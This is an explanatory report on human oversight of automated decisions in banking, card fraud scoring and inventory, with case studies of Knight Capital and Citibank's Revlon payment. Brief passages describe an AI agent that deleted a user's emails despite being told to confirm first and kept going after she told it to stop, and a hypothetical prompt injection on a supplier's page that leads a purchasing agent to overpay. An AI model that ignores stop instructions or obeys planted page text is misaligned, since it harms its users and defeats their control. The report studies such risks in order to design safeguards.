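# Automated software in banking, retail and inventory control, and how much human oversight it needs

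## What the software decides and where people can check it

Banks, card companies and retailers use software to make many routine decisions, usually without an employee reviewing each one. Programs approve or refuse card payments, move money between accounts, check new customers against sanctions lists, grant or decline loans, and order more stock when a shelf runs low. Automated decision software means any program that decides or acts without a person approving each case. Human oversight means anything people do to catch and correct its mistakes, from signing off each payment to reading complaints a month later. Oversight takes time and wages, and reviewers miss things, so a firm has to choose where to use it.

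### Rules, models and agents

The simplest automated decision software follows fixed rules. A grocer's stock program, for example, might order 50 cartons of milk whenever fewer than 20 remain. A person chooses both numbers, and the program goes wrong when that person chooses badly or the stock count is wrong. Anyone who reads the rule can work out why the program placed an order.

A statistical model works from past cases. A lender's model uses figures such as income, existing debt and missed payments to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay, and the lender picks a cut-off. A fitting procedure, rather than a person, sets how much a missed payment counts, based on the records of earlier borrowers. The lender can therefore know roughly how often the model errs without knowing which of today's applicants it has misjudged. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study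 of AI in consumer finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns that a model's reliability can fall after a firm has tested it, as products, fraud patterns and customer behaviour change.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) that receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps. An agent asked to find a better savings account and move the money could search the web, compare rates, fill in an application and start the transfer, without a programmer having set the order. It might take different steps for the same task a week later. Agents barely appeared in industry surveys two years ago, but Mills reports that more than half of the firms in recent surveys are now piloting or deploying them, mostly in narrow roles and under human supervision.

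Adopting newer technology does not necessarily reduce people's role in decisions. Mills points out that when a lender already assesses loans automatically, adding AI leaves the role of its staff largely unchanged. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice that an agent's capability does not determine. A designer can make a very capable agent ask permission at every step, or let one that can only do arithmetic run all day unattended.

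### Where people stand

A company whose software pays its suppliers can control the payments in four ways. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a manager must approve each payment before the software sends it. Under live monitoring ("human on the loop"), the software sends payments without waiting for approval, while a clerk watches and can stop the run. In review after the fact, an accountant checks a sample of payments, the monthly totals or suppliers' complaints once the money has gone. A hard limit is a cap on the amount, rate or type of action, enforced by something outside the payment software. For example, the company's bank might refuse any single payment above $20,000.

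With AI agents, it matters a lot that limits are enforced outside the agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret. A mail server set to refuse deletions would have blocked them however the agent interpreted her instruction.

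A hard limit restrains only the quantity it caps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. One supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is within the cap, but together they could total 2 million rupees because nobody had limited the number of orders or the monthly total.

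Mills describes the person's position using five roles taken from Feng and colleagues. The last column of the table loosely matches these roles to the terms above.

| Role of the person | What the person does | Example from Mills | Nearest form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Does the task and calls on AI for help | AI summarises a product's terms | None needed: the person acts |
| Collaborator | Plans and works together with the AI | Person and AI compare savings products | Shared work |
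| Consultant | Gives guidance while the AI leads | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Prior approval of plans |
| Approver | Signs off key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval | Prior approval of some actions |
| Observer | Sets boundaries and monitors results | AI carries out actions and logs them | Live monitoring or review after the fact, within hard limits |

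Mills uses "consultant" for the AI in his executive summary, where the AI recommends and the person decides, but for the person in his main text. The term also refers to the person in the table and in Feng and colleagues' work.

An approver has less control than the name suggests. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, an approver sees only the problems that the agent cannot resolve and the actions that count as consequential. Someone, or the agent itself, must first recognise which actions are consequential, and they list this as an open question. Their observer can read a log and use an emergency off-switch but has no other control, whereas the observer in Mills can step in when a system leaves its agreed limits. A bank that promised its regulator "an observer" could build either kind. Responsibility is also less clear for approvers and observers. According to *FCA publishes landmark Mills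 Review into AI and retail financial services*, a summary by the law firm TLT, Britain's rules on the personal accountability of senior managers can handle the operator, collaborator and consultant roles but are strained by the approver and observer roles.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how it can lead people to overlook a problem that the system failed to flag, or to act on wrong advice. Some people trust the machine's judgement more than their own, while others accept its output because doing so takes less effort. In the *Bias in the Loop* (2025) experiment, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors.

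Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with a coding agent that asked permission before it ran commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing such prompts with its own automatic check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the low overall rate may overstate the check's advantage over human reviewers. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

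Reviewers in an independent experiment did better, but still not well. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which overstepped what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the actions that overstepped. Another group could set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide those cases one by one. They let through about 60% of the actions that overstepped, nearly all by approving them.

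More than a third of the actions in that simulated day were wrong. Bank staff who see one bad case in thousands have far less reason to stay alert, so their catch rate may be closer to Anthropic's figure.

People can check software's work carefully and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing coding agents, the 36 participants tested the code and looked at its results, but their checks never turned up the particular evidence they needed to notice a hidden defect. They felt about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others. Similarly, a bank manager whose approval screen shows an amount and a payee's name, but not the invoice, lacks evidence that could expose an error.

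Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with one from the general public and found that both rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. They did the latter in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Rejecting good payments costs money, so any estimate of what a check costs has to include these errors.

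### Speed and volume

India's Unified Payments Interface, which moves money instantly between bank accounts, carried 241.6 billion transactions in the financial year 2025–26, according to the government figure that Darapaneni and colleagues cite. That averages about 7,700 a second. If bank employees spent 30 seconds on each one, about 230,000 of them would have to be working at any given moment, day and night. With card payments, the shop's terminal must also receive an answer before a person could read the amount.

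When firms require prior approval at such volumes, reviewers tend to approve requests without scrutinizing them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation", in which requests arrive faster than people can weigh them, approval becomes a reflex, and reviewers may over time lose the skill to judge the work at all. This condition can last a long time before a failure reveals it.

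Experienced users of AI agents seem to move from approving actions beforehand to monitoring them live. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that these users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more. Waiting to inspect the finished result is riskier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review does not reliably catch agents' errors and that testers cannot list every possible sequence of actions beforehand, so people must decide which actions are costly or irreversible and supervise those while they are under way.

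### Whether a check pays

A rough test compares what a check saves with what it costs. The check pays if

*chance of error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check + cost of the delay*

Whether a human check saves more than it costs can depend on the size of the transaction, as two invented examples show. In both, the software errs once in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. On a $50 card payment, the check saves an average of 1/10,000 × 0.8 × $50, or $0.004. If it costs $2 of an employee's time, the firm spends 500 times what it saves. On a $10 million transfer, the check saves an average of 1/10,000 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $800, while a more careful check costs perhaps $20.

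An 80% catch rate is optimistic, given the experiments. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, checking the transfer would still save $136, while even a perfect reviewer would save only half a cent on the card payment. For amounts in between, whether a check is worth its cost depends on the catch rate. A $20 check breaks even on a transfer of $250,000 if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but the transfer must be almost $1.5 million if the reviewer catches only 13.6%.

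Delay can make checking a large transfer cost more than it saves. If the sender of the $10 million owes 5% annual interest on late money, a one-day delay costs about $1,370, more than the $800 that the check saves. The check is worth doing if it takes ten minutes, but not if the transfer has to wait until morning.

The loss is smaller when an action is reversible, which depends on how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo it. If the bank could recover 95% of a misdirected $10 million, the remaining loss would be $500,000 and the check would save $40. If it could recover 99%, the check would save $8 and no longer cover its $20 cost. The chance of recovery shrinks with time because the recipient can withdraw the money, so a nominally reversible error can be undone only if somebody notices it soon enough. Mills expects firms to follow roughly this logic, automating routine and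 easily reversed work first and keeping stronger controls on actions that are high in value or materially affect a customer.

### What the test leaves out

When a lender's model wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, and little of it enters the lender's calculation of its own gains and losses. Human review is also poor protection against bias in the model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found in an experiment that 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an account of the same research, adds that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and that their own biases still influenced decisions when the AI was fair.

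Darapaneni and colleagues also leave legal rights out of the cost-benefit calculation, treating them as a fixed constraint. Where the law requires a person's involvement, as European data protection law does for certain decisions with legal effects on people, the firm must provide it even if the cost outweighs the benefit.

The test also treats every decision as separate, but software repeats its errors. An agent that misreads a supplier's page keeps placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops it, whereas a clerk who misreads it places one. Darapaneni and colleagues include this repetition in a formula for the expected cost per action, *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*). Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of one review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* the strength with which errors spread. If errors do not spread (*β* =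 0), the cheapest policy is to review every action when *h* exceeds *c* and none otherwise. With *β* at 1.5, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when *h* is three-tenths of *c*, and 8% when *h* is eight-tenths of *c*. They offer the formula as a conceptual model and know of no estimates for its terms. The formula also assumes that a review catches every error, which the experiments on reviewers contradict.

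Because software can repeat the same error across many payments, checking a sample can be worth more than the value of each check considered alone would suggest. Suppose a faulty update charges every customer twice for a $50 purchase. Left undetected over 100,000 payments, it would overcharge customers by $5 million. Checking 100 payments at $2 each would cost $200 and almost certainly expose the fault. But if a fault affected only one payment in 10,000, a sample of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of including an affected payment.

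## Card payments approved or refused in milliseconds

Whether to approve a card payment is among the smallest and most frequent decisions that banks leave to software. Visa's network carried more than 127 billion transactions in 2018, or about 4,000 a second, according to PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* (2019). Cashiers once looked up each card in a book of stolen account numbers or telephoned a call centre for approval. Visa began scoring payments with a neural network, a kind of statistical model, in 1993. People still work on card fraud, mostly by setting the rules beforehand or handling customers' complaints afterwards.

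### From the shop to the bank and back

Suppose a customer, Maria, pays €60 for shoes. The shop's terminal sends the card number, the amount and some details of the sale to the acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles the shop's card payments. The acquirer forwards the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the issuer, the bank that gave Maria her card. The issuer's software approves or refuses the payment, and the reply returns by the same route. The industry calls this step authorisation, and Visa (2026) says the issuer answers in seconds. An approval normally commits the issuer to pay, but the money moves later. The route is the same when an AI agent pays on a customer's behalf.

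Before the request reaches the issuer, the network can add a fraud score. Visa (2019) reports that its model examines more than 500 attributes of a payment, and that the scoring alone takes about one millisecond. The attributes include the amount, the time of day, whether the sale is online or in a shop, and whether the customer has bought there before, according to PaymentsJournal. The score runs from 1, the least risky, to 99, the most risky, but a score of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of fraud.

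Visa supplies the score, and the issuer decides what to do with it. An issuer might approve everything below 85, refuse everything above 95, and send Maria a text message if the score falls in between. The issuer's staff choose those cut-offs. Other rules don't use the score, such as one that refuses any card its owner has reported stolen. Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025) ranks suspected fraud second by value among the reasons for refusals, behind insufficient funds and ahead of payments that exceed the approved amount.

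Most figures on how well this works come from the card networks. Visa claimed in 2019 that its scoring helped to prevent about $25 billion of fraud a year, an estimate that depends on judging which refused payments would have been fraudulent. In 2026 it claimed an average approval rate of 96.3% for payments through one of its platforms, yet its 2025 guide put the overall approval rate in the United States below 87%. The two rates cover different payments, so they don't contradict each other, but either one alone would be misleading.

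When the issuer's system is down or too slow to answer, the network can reply in its place, a service known as stand-in processing. The issuer sets the rules beforehand. It might tell the network to approve payments up to €100, to stop at €300 per card per day, and to refuse any card on a list of stolen ones. Once its system is running again, the issuer receives a record of the payments and updates its customers' accounts. The network may not know a customer's current balance, so the issuer accepts some extra risk of fraud and overspending to avoid leaving its customers unable to pay. Low caps keep that risk small while nobody at the bank can see the payments.

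### Why most alarms are false

A fraud score can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. In an invented batch of 1,000,000 payments, 1,000 are fraudulent, and the system flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
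| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About one flagged payment in seven is fraudulent. If the bank refused all of them, it would turn away about six honest customers for each fraud it stopped, and 200 frauds would still get through.

The flags make human review practical. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which professional fraud analysts who could see a model's score took an average of 51 seconds per payment, including an allowance for cases they passed to a senior colleague. At that speed, the 5,795 flagged payments would take about 82 hours to review, or two weeks' work for one person. All 1,000,000 would take about 14,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people.

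Real fraud is rarer than in the invented batch. The Bank of Greece counted one fraudulent payment in every 9,300 card payments in the first half of 2026, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Απάτες με κάρτες* (2026) reports. The euro-area rate was 0.016%, or one in 6,250, in the first half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026). At the euro-area rate, the same system would catch 128 frauds per million payments and flag about 5,000 honest ones, so only one in 40 flagged payments would be fraudulent.

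That estimate is probably too gloomy, because such statistics mostly omit fraud that banks block. In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts card fraud losses at £594.9 million in 2025 and prevented card fraud at another £1.33 billion. UK Finance is the banks' own trade body, and prevented fraud is harder to verify than losses. But if the figures are roughly right, criminals attempted more than three times as much card fraud as they completed.

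Staff can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off score. Suppose a higher cut-off catches only 60% of the fraud in the example batch but flags just 0.1% of the honest payments. The system would flag 600 fraudulent payments and 999 honest ones, so three in eight flagged payments would be fraudulent, but it would miss 400 frauds instead of 200. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many honest customers the bank will inconvenience to stop one fraud, and the software applies that decision to every payment until somebody changes it.

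### What fraud analysts add

Many companies send suspicious payments to a monitoring centre, where analysts examine alerts around the clock. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) estimate that this could reduce the false positive rate (the share of honest payments that the system flags) by 5%, but it requires a lot of expensive labour.

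Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the analysts' work more directly. They studied an online merchant, which can hold an order while a person reviews it, unlike a bank answering a shop's terminal. The merchant's model scored orders from 0 to 1,000. Software approved the 82.1% of orders that scored below 500 and refused the 3.2% that scored above 617. Analysts reviewed most of the rest.

Three analysts judged past orders from that middle band, 500 in each of seven versions of the experiment. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent. The analysts could approve an order, refuse it or pass it to a senior colleague. At first they saw only the order and the card's history. Later they also saw the model's score, and after that a list of the six factors that influenced the score most. Two versions replaced the real factors with random or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the order's time stamp.

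| What the analysts saw | Average time | Fraud caught | Honest orders refused | Revenue lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79 seconds | 49% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51 seconds | 49% | 12% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and real explanation (three methods) | 58–67 seconds | 38–41% | 8–12% | 9.7–11.6% |
| Details, score and meaningless explanation (two kinds) | 56–62 seconds | 30–39% | about 10% | 9.0–9.7% |

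The score made the analysts faster and spared some honest customers from refusal, but the analysts still missed about half of the fraud. Much of the time was saved because the analysts were more confident and referred fewer orders to a senior colleague. The share referred fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. The researchers counted each referral as ten extra minutes, so the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order.

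None of the three explanation methods significantly changed the revenue lost or the error rates, and two of them significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts still felt more confident in their decisions when they saw real explanations. A bank that asked its staff whether they liked such a tool would therefore probably get a favourable answer, even if the tool slowed them down without improving their decisions.

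The measure of lost revenue assigns a different cost to each kind of error. Refusing an honest €100 order counts as an €80 loss: €50 for the even chance of losing the sale and €30 for the chance of losing the customer's later business. Approving a fraudulent €100 order counts as a €300 loss, because the merchant loses the goods, pays charges and may attract more fraud. The researchers compared these losses with the revenue from perfect decisions, valuing each honest customer's future purchases at three times the current order.

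These weights also show that mediocre reviewers can be worth having. If fraudulent and honest orders had the same average value, approving the whole middle band would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, and refusing all of it would lose 20%. The analysts lost about 9%. They did better than either rule even though they caught only half of the fraud, because the software had left them the uncertain cases.

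The experiment had only three analysts, so it is weak evidence about fraud teams in general. They always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the extra speed when they saw it. One of them said the experiment was less stressful than real work because it involved far fewer payments. It was still more realistic than an earlier experiment with the same three people, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021), in which half of the payments were fraudulent. There, explanations appeared to restore accuracy that the analysts had lost when they saw the score. That benefit disappeared in the later experiment, which used a realistic fraud rate and included money in its measure of success.

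Analysts' time is limited, so the number of payments referred to them also matters. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) argues that before software refers a case, it should consider the length of the queue as well as whether a person would judge the case better. When a sale or an attack triggers thousands of alerts at once, a payment that would merit review at a quieter time may not be worth delaying for one.

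### The cardholder as a check

The bank can also ask the customer to confirm the payment, for example by text message. Maria knows whether she is buying shoes, information that neither the model nor an analyst has. Her confirmation is a form of prior approval that takes none of the bank's staff time.

European law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means customers must prove who they are in two different ways, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule does not apply (EBA, 2025). These payments may be riskier for other reasons too, so the gap probably overstates the effect of authentication.

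Criminals have responded by targeting the customer. According to UK Finance, they trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to buy things online or add the victim's card to a phone. Cases of remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details without the card, rose by 13% in 2025 to 3.2 million. The average loss per case has fallen from £300 to £132 in about a decade, which UK Finance attributes partly to the extra checks.

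In the most recent British figures, for the first half of 2026, remote purchase losses fell by 10% and cases by 19% after campaigns that warned customers not to share passcodes, as The Paypers' *UK Finance* reports. Losses from lost and stolen cards rose by 10% over the same period, and losses from scams in which victims make bank transfers themselves rose by 22%. The timing of the fall in remote purchase fraud fits the banks' view that the warnings worked but does not prove it, since criminals may have moved to other methods.

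### Honest payments refused

False declines are legitimate payments that the issuer or merchant refuses as suspected fraud. The fraud statistics above do not count them. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin that put wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because a blocked payment is often not a lost sale. In another Javelin study, which Visa cites, 51% of cardholders affected by a false decline paid at the same shop with another card. However, in the 2015 report, 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a decline.

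Better models can reduce these errors considerably. Wedge and colleagues, who included staff of the Spanish bank BBVA, worked with about 900 million of the bank's card transactions. Their model combined the details of each payment with the card's history, such as the customer's average spending and the number of countries where they had used the card. They compared it with the scores from BBVA's existing system on 1.852 million past payments, with both set to catch about 89% of the fraud.

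The new model wrongly flagged 53,592 payments, compared with 289,124 for the existing system, but it would have cost the bank more (€678,283 against €444,560) because the frauds it missed were larger. When the researchers weighted each payment's risk by its amount, false alarms rose to 133,254, still 54% fewer than under the existing system, and the cost fell to €255,066. The number of missed frauds hardly differed between the three versions, so a bank that chose by the number of errors alone would have picked the most expensive one.

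The test is less informative about everyday payments because it used only cards that had been used fraudulently at some point. About 2.3% of the test payments were fraudulent, compared with 0.014% in the full data, so a much larger share of alarms would be false in ordinary traffic. The researchers had also not yet tried the model on live payments.

The study's cost calculation helps to explain why a bank might tolerate many false declines. For each refused sale, it counted only the issuer's lost fee, 1.75% of the price, and assumed that half of the sales would succeed on a second try. By this method, the existing system's false alarms cost the issuer €319,422, which corresponds to about €36.5 million of refused honest purchases. The calculation left out the disruption to shops and customers.

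The fee on Maria's €60 shoes is about €1.05. An issuer that has to refund fraud could therefore refuse 57 honest €60 payments before it lost as much in fees as it would on one €60 fraud. The online merchant in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment would break even at fewer than four refused honest payments per fraud. The issuer's figure leaves out customers who switch to another bank's card for good, so the true gap between issuer and merchant is smaller. Still, a system that refuses six honest payments for each fraud it stops, as in the invented batch, could make money for the issuer while the shop loses money.

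### Who pays when fraud gets through

Customers can dispute a payment they did not make. If the issuer accepts the complaint, it can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant through the acquirer. The merchant can contest this, for instance with proof of delivery, but loses both the sale and the goods if the chargeback stands. Online merchants can avoid some of these losses by using 3D Secure, a system in which the issuer checks the customer's identity during the purchase. According to Visa's guide, responsibility for a fraudulent charge then passes from the merchant to the issuer, which made the check.

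How much of a fraud loss the cardholder bears depends on the country. In Britain, customers receive a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases, according to UK Finance research reported by FF News. Across the EEA, users bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, and the share ranged from 12% to over 87% between countries, according to PwC. In Greece, cardholders bore 62% of the €9.6 million lost in the first half of 2026, the payment companies that serve merchants 30%, and the issuers 8%. The British figure is a share of cases and the others are shares of money lost, so they are not strictly comparable, but the differences are too large for that to explain them all.

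Who bears the fraud losses matters for oversight because the issuer chooses the cut-off. A British bank that refunds nearly every victim has a direct financial reason to catch fraud. A Greek issuer pays for little of the fraud it lets through and loses only a fee when it refuses an honest payment. It therefore has less financial reason to pay for better checks of either kind, which leaves more for regulators and card networks to do.

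Card fraud losses are large in total but small compared with what people spend. European losses reached €1.329 billion in 2024, 29% more than in 2023. In the second half of 2025, the value of card fraud in the euro area fell slightly, and a fraudulent card payment averaged around €100, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). British losses in 2025 were about 5.7p per £100 spent on cards, down from 8.4p in 2016.

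### Why prior approval would add so little

Figures from Greece support the conclusion of the earlier invented example of a $50 card payment, that human review costs more than the fraud it would be expected to prevent. Fraud takes about €1 of every €5,700 spent by card, so the expected fraud on an average payment of €42 is less than one cent. A 51-second review costs 28 cents if an analyst costs €20 an hour. Allowing for the fraud that software already blocks might triple the saving, but it would still be far less than the cost.

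If one flagged payment in seven is fraudulent and the average fraud is €69, as in Greece, each flag carries an expected loss of about €9.50. An analyst who reviews flagged payments and catches half of that fraud saves far more than 28 cents per flag. The shop's terminal cannot wait for the review, so the bank can either refuse the payment and contact the customer, or approve it and investigate before the next one.

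Some attacks also can't be detected from any single payment. In an enumeration attack, criminals use software to try huge numbers of card details until some work. Each attempt may look like an ordinary small purchase, and the attack is visible only in the pattern across many shops, which a clerk approving payments one at a time would have little chance of spotting. Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026) recounts Visa's claim, made in describing its own defences, that such attacks rose by 35% in the year to the first half of 2026, while losses from the card details they exposed fell by 21.4%.

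The system also depends on feedback about its mistakes, and the bank gets much better feedback on missed fraud than on false declines. Millions of cardholders check their statements and report charges they didn't make, though often days or weeks late. When the software wrongly refuses Maria's purchase of shoes, she may just use another card. No dispute follows, and the bank's records may still list the purchase as a suspected fraud that it stopped. If the bank trains its next model on those records, the model may refuse similar purchases.

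Regular audits can help a card issuer estimate how many honest customers it refuses, which chargebacks cannot show. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that fraud teams investigate randomly chosen cases and let software decide alone only where recent results support it, leaving the other cases to analysts. An issuer could apply the same idea to refusals by contacting a random sample of refused customers each week. A few hundred calls would give it an estimate.

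## Costly errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup, without and with human approval

A mistaken card payment usually costs a bank tens of euros, but a mistaken wire transfer or share order can cost it hundreds of millions, so banks often ask people to approve large transactions. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when its software sent out millions of share orders that no person had approved. Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, made three enormous errors between 2020 and 2024, each after at least one person had looked at the transaction and let it go ahead. In all four cases, software carried out a person's small mistake on a huge scale.

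### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. Its program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges. No employee approved the smaller orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, investigated the failure and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

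SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone had switched it on after that, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

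In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace the old Power Peg function and reused its "flag", a marker on an incoming order that had switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

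When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, and the server kept buying and selling long after it had completed the 212 customer orders it received. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

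### Warnings that stopped nothing

At 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems began sending emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened, almost twice as long as the faulty trading later lasted. A group of employees received 97 of these emails before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

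Once the market was open, senior employees who were monitoring positions live saw a large one building up, but their monitoring tool was poor. It did not show the limit for each account, so they had to know it by heart. It also raised no alarm when a position passed its limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were collecting in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from.

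Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Technicians searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too. It was natural to suspect the new code on its first day of use, but if Knight had disconnected SMARS before trying anything, the wrong guess would only have delayed some orders.

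### The limit that Knight lacked

Knight had no hard limit that would block new orders once the firm's total positions grew too large, although an SEC rule already required one. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, enforcing the account's limit would have stopped SMARS within the first second.

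Such a tight limit might also have halted trading on ordinary days, because the account held other positions. A much looser limit would still have prevented most of the damage. At its average pace, SMARS would have reached a $100 million limit and stopped after about 40 seconds. If losses rose in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but it did not send this information to SMARS. Knight limited the price at which SMARS could trade, but the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had, and it could not restrict the number of orders sent.

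Human review could have prevented the loss if Knight had used it during the installation. Once trading began, nobody could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. A second technician would have had several days to compare the eight servers, and any mismatch would have been a clear error because all eight should have held the same code.

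Knight's managers reviewed its controls too narrowly. Compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that was supposed to confirm that the controls complied with the SEC's rule. Because of a drafting error, it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying. He did not notice the error, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar one.

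Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. By then Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Citibank, Citigroup's main banking arm, was the agent for a group of lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed on Revlon's payments to them. On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, which repaid the whole loan three years early.

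Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the resulting lawsuit in New York, described in his 2021 ruling how this happened. Citibank's loan software had no easy way to pay only the interest in this case. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then divert the principal (the original sum lent) to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. This required entering the wash account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal". They filled in only "principal", whose name suggested that it was enough.

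Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. One contractor entered it, a second checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three believed that filling in the one field would keep the principal in the bank, and the manager noted in his approval that the principal was going to the wash account. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. Because the bank intended to send out interest, the warning looked normal.

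Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it. He relied on a New York doctrine called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed, even if the money was paid by mistake, as long as the creditor had no notice of the mistake. The payments matched Revlon's debt to the penny, and Furman thought the lenders could reasonably assume that such a sophisticated bank would not send $900 million by accident.

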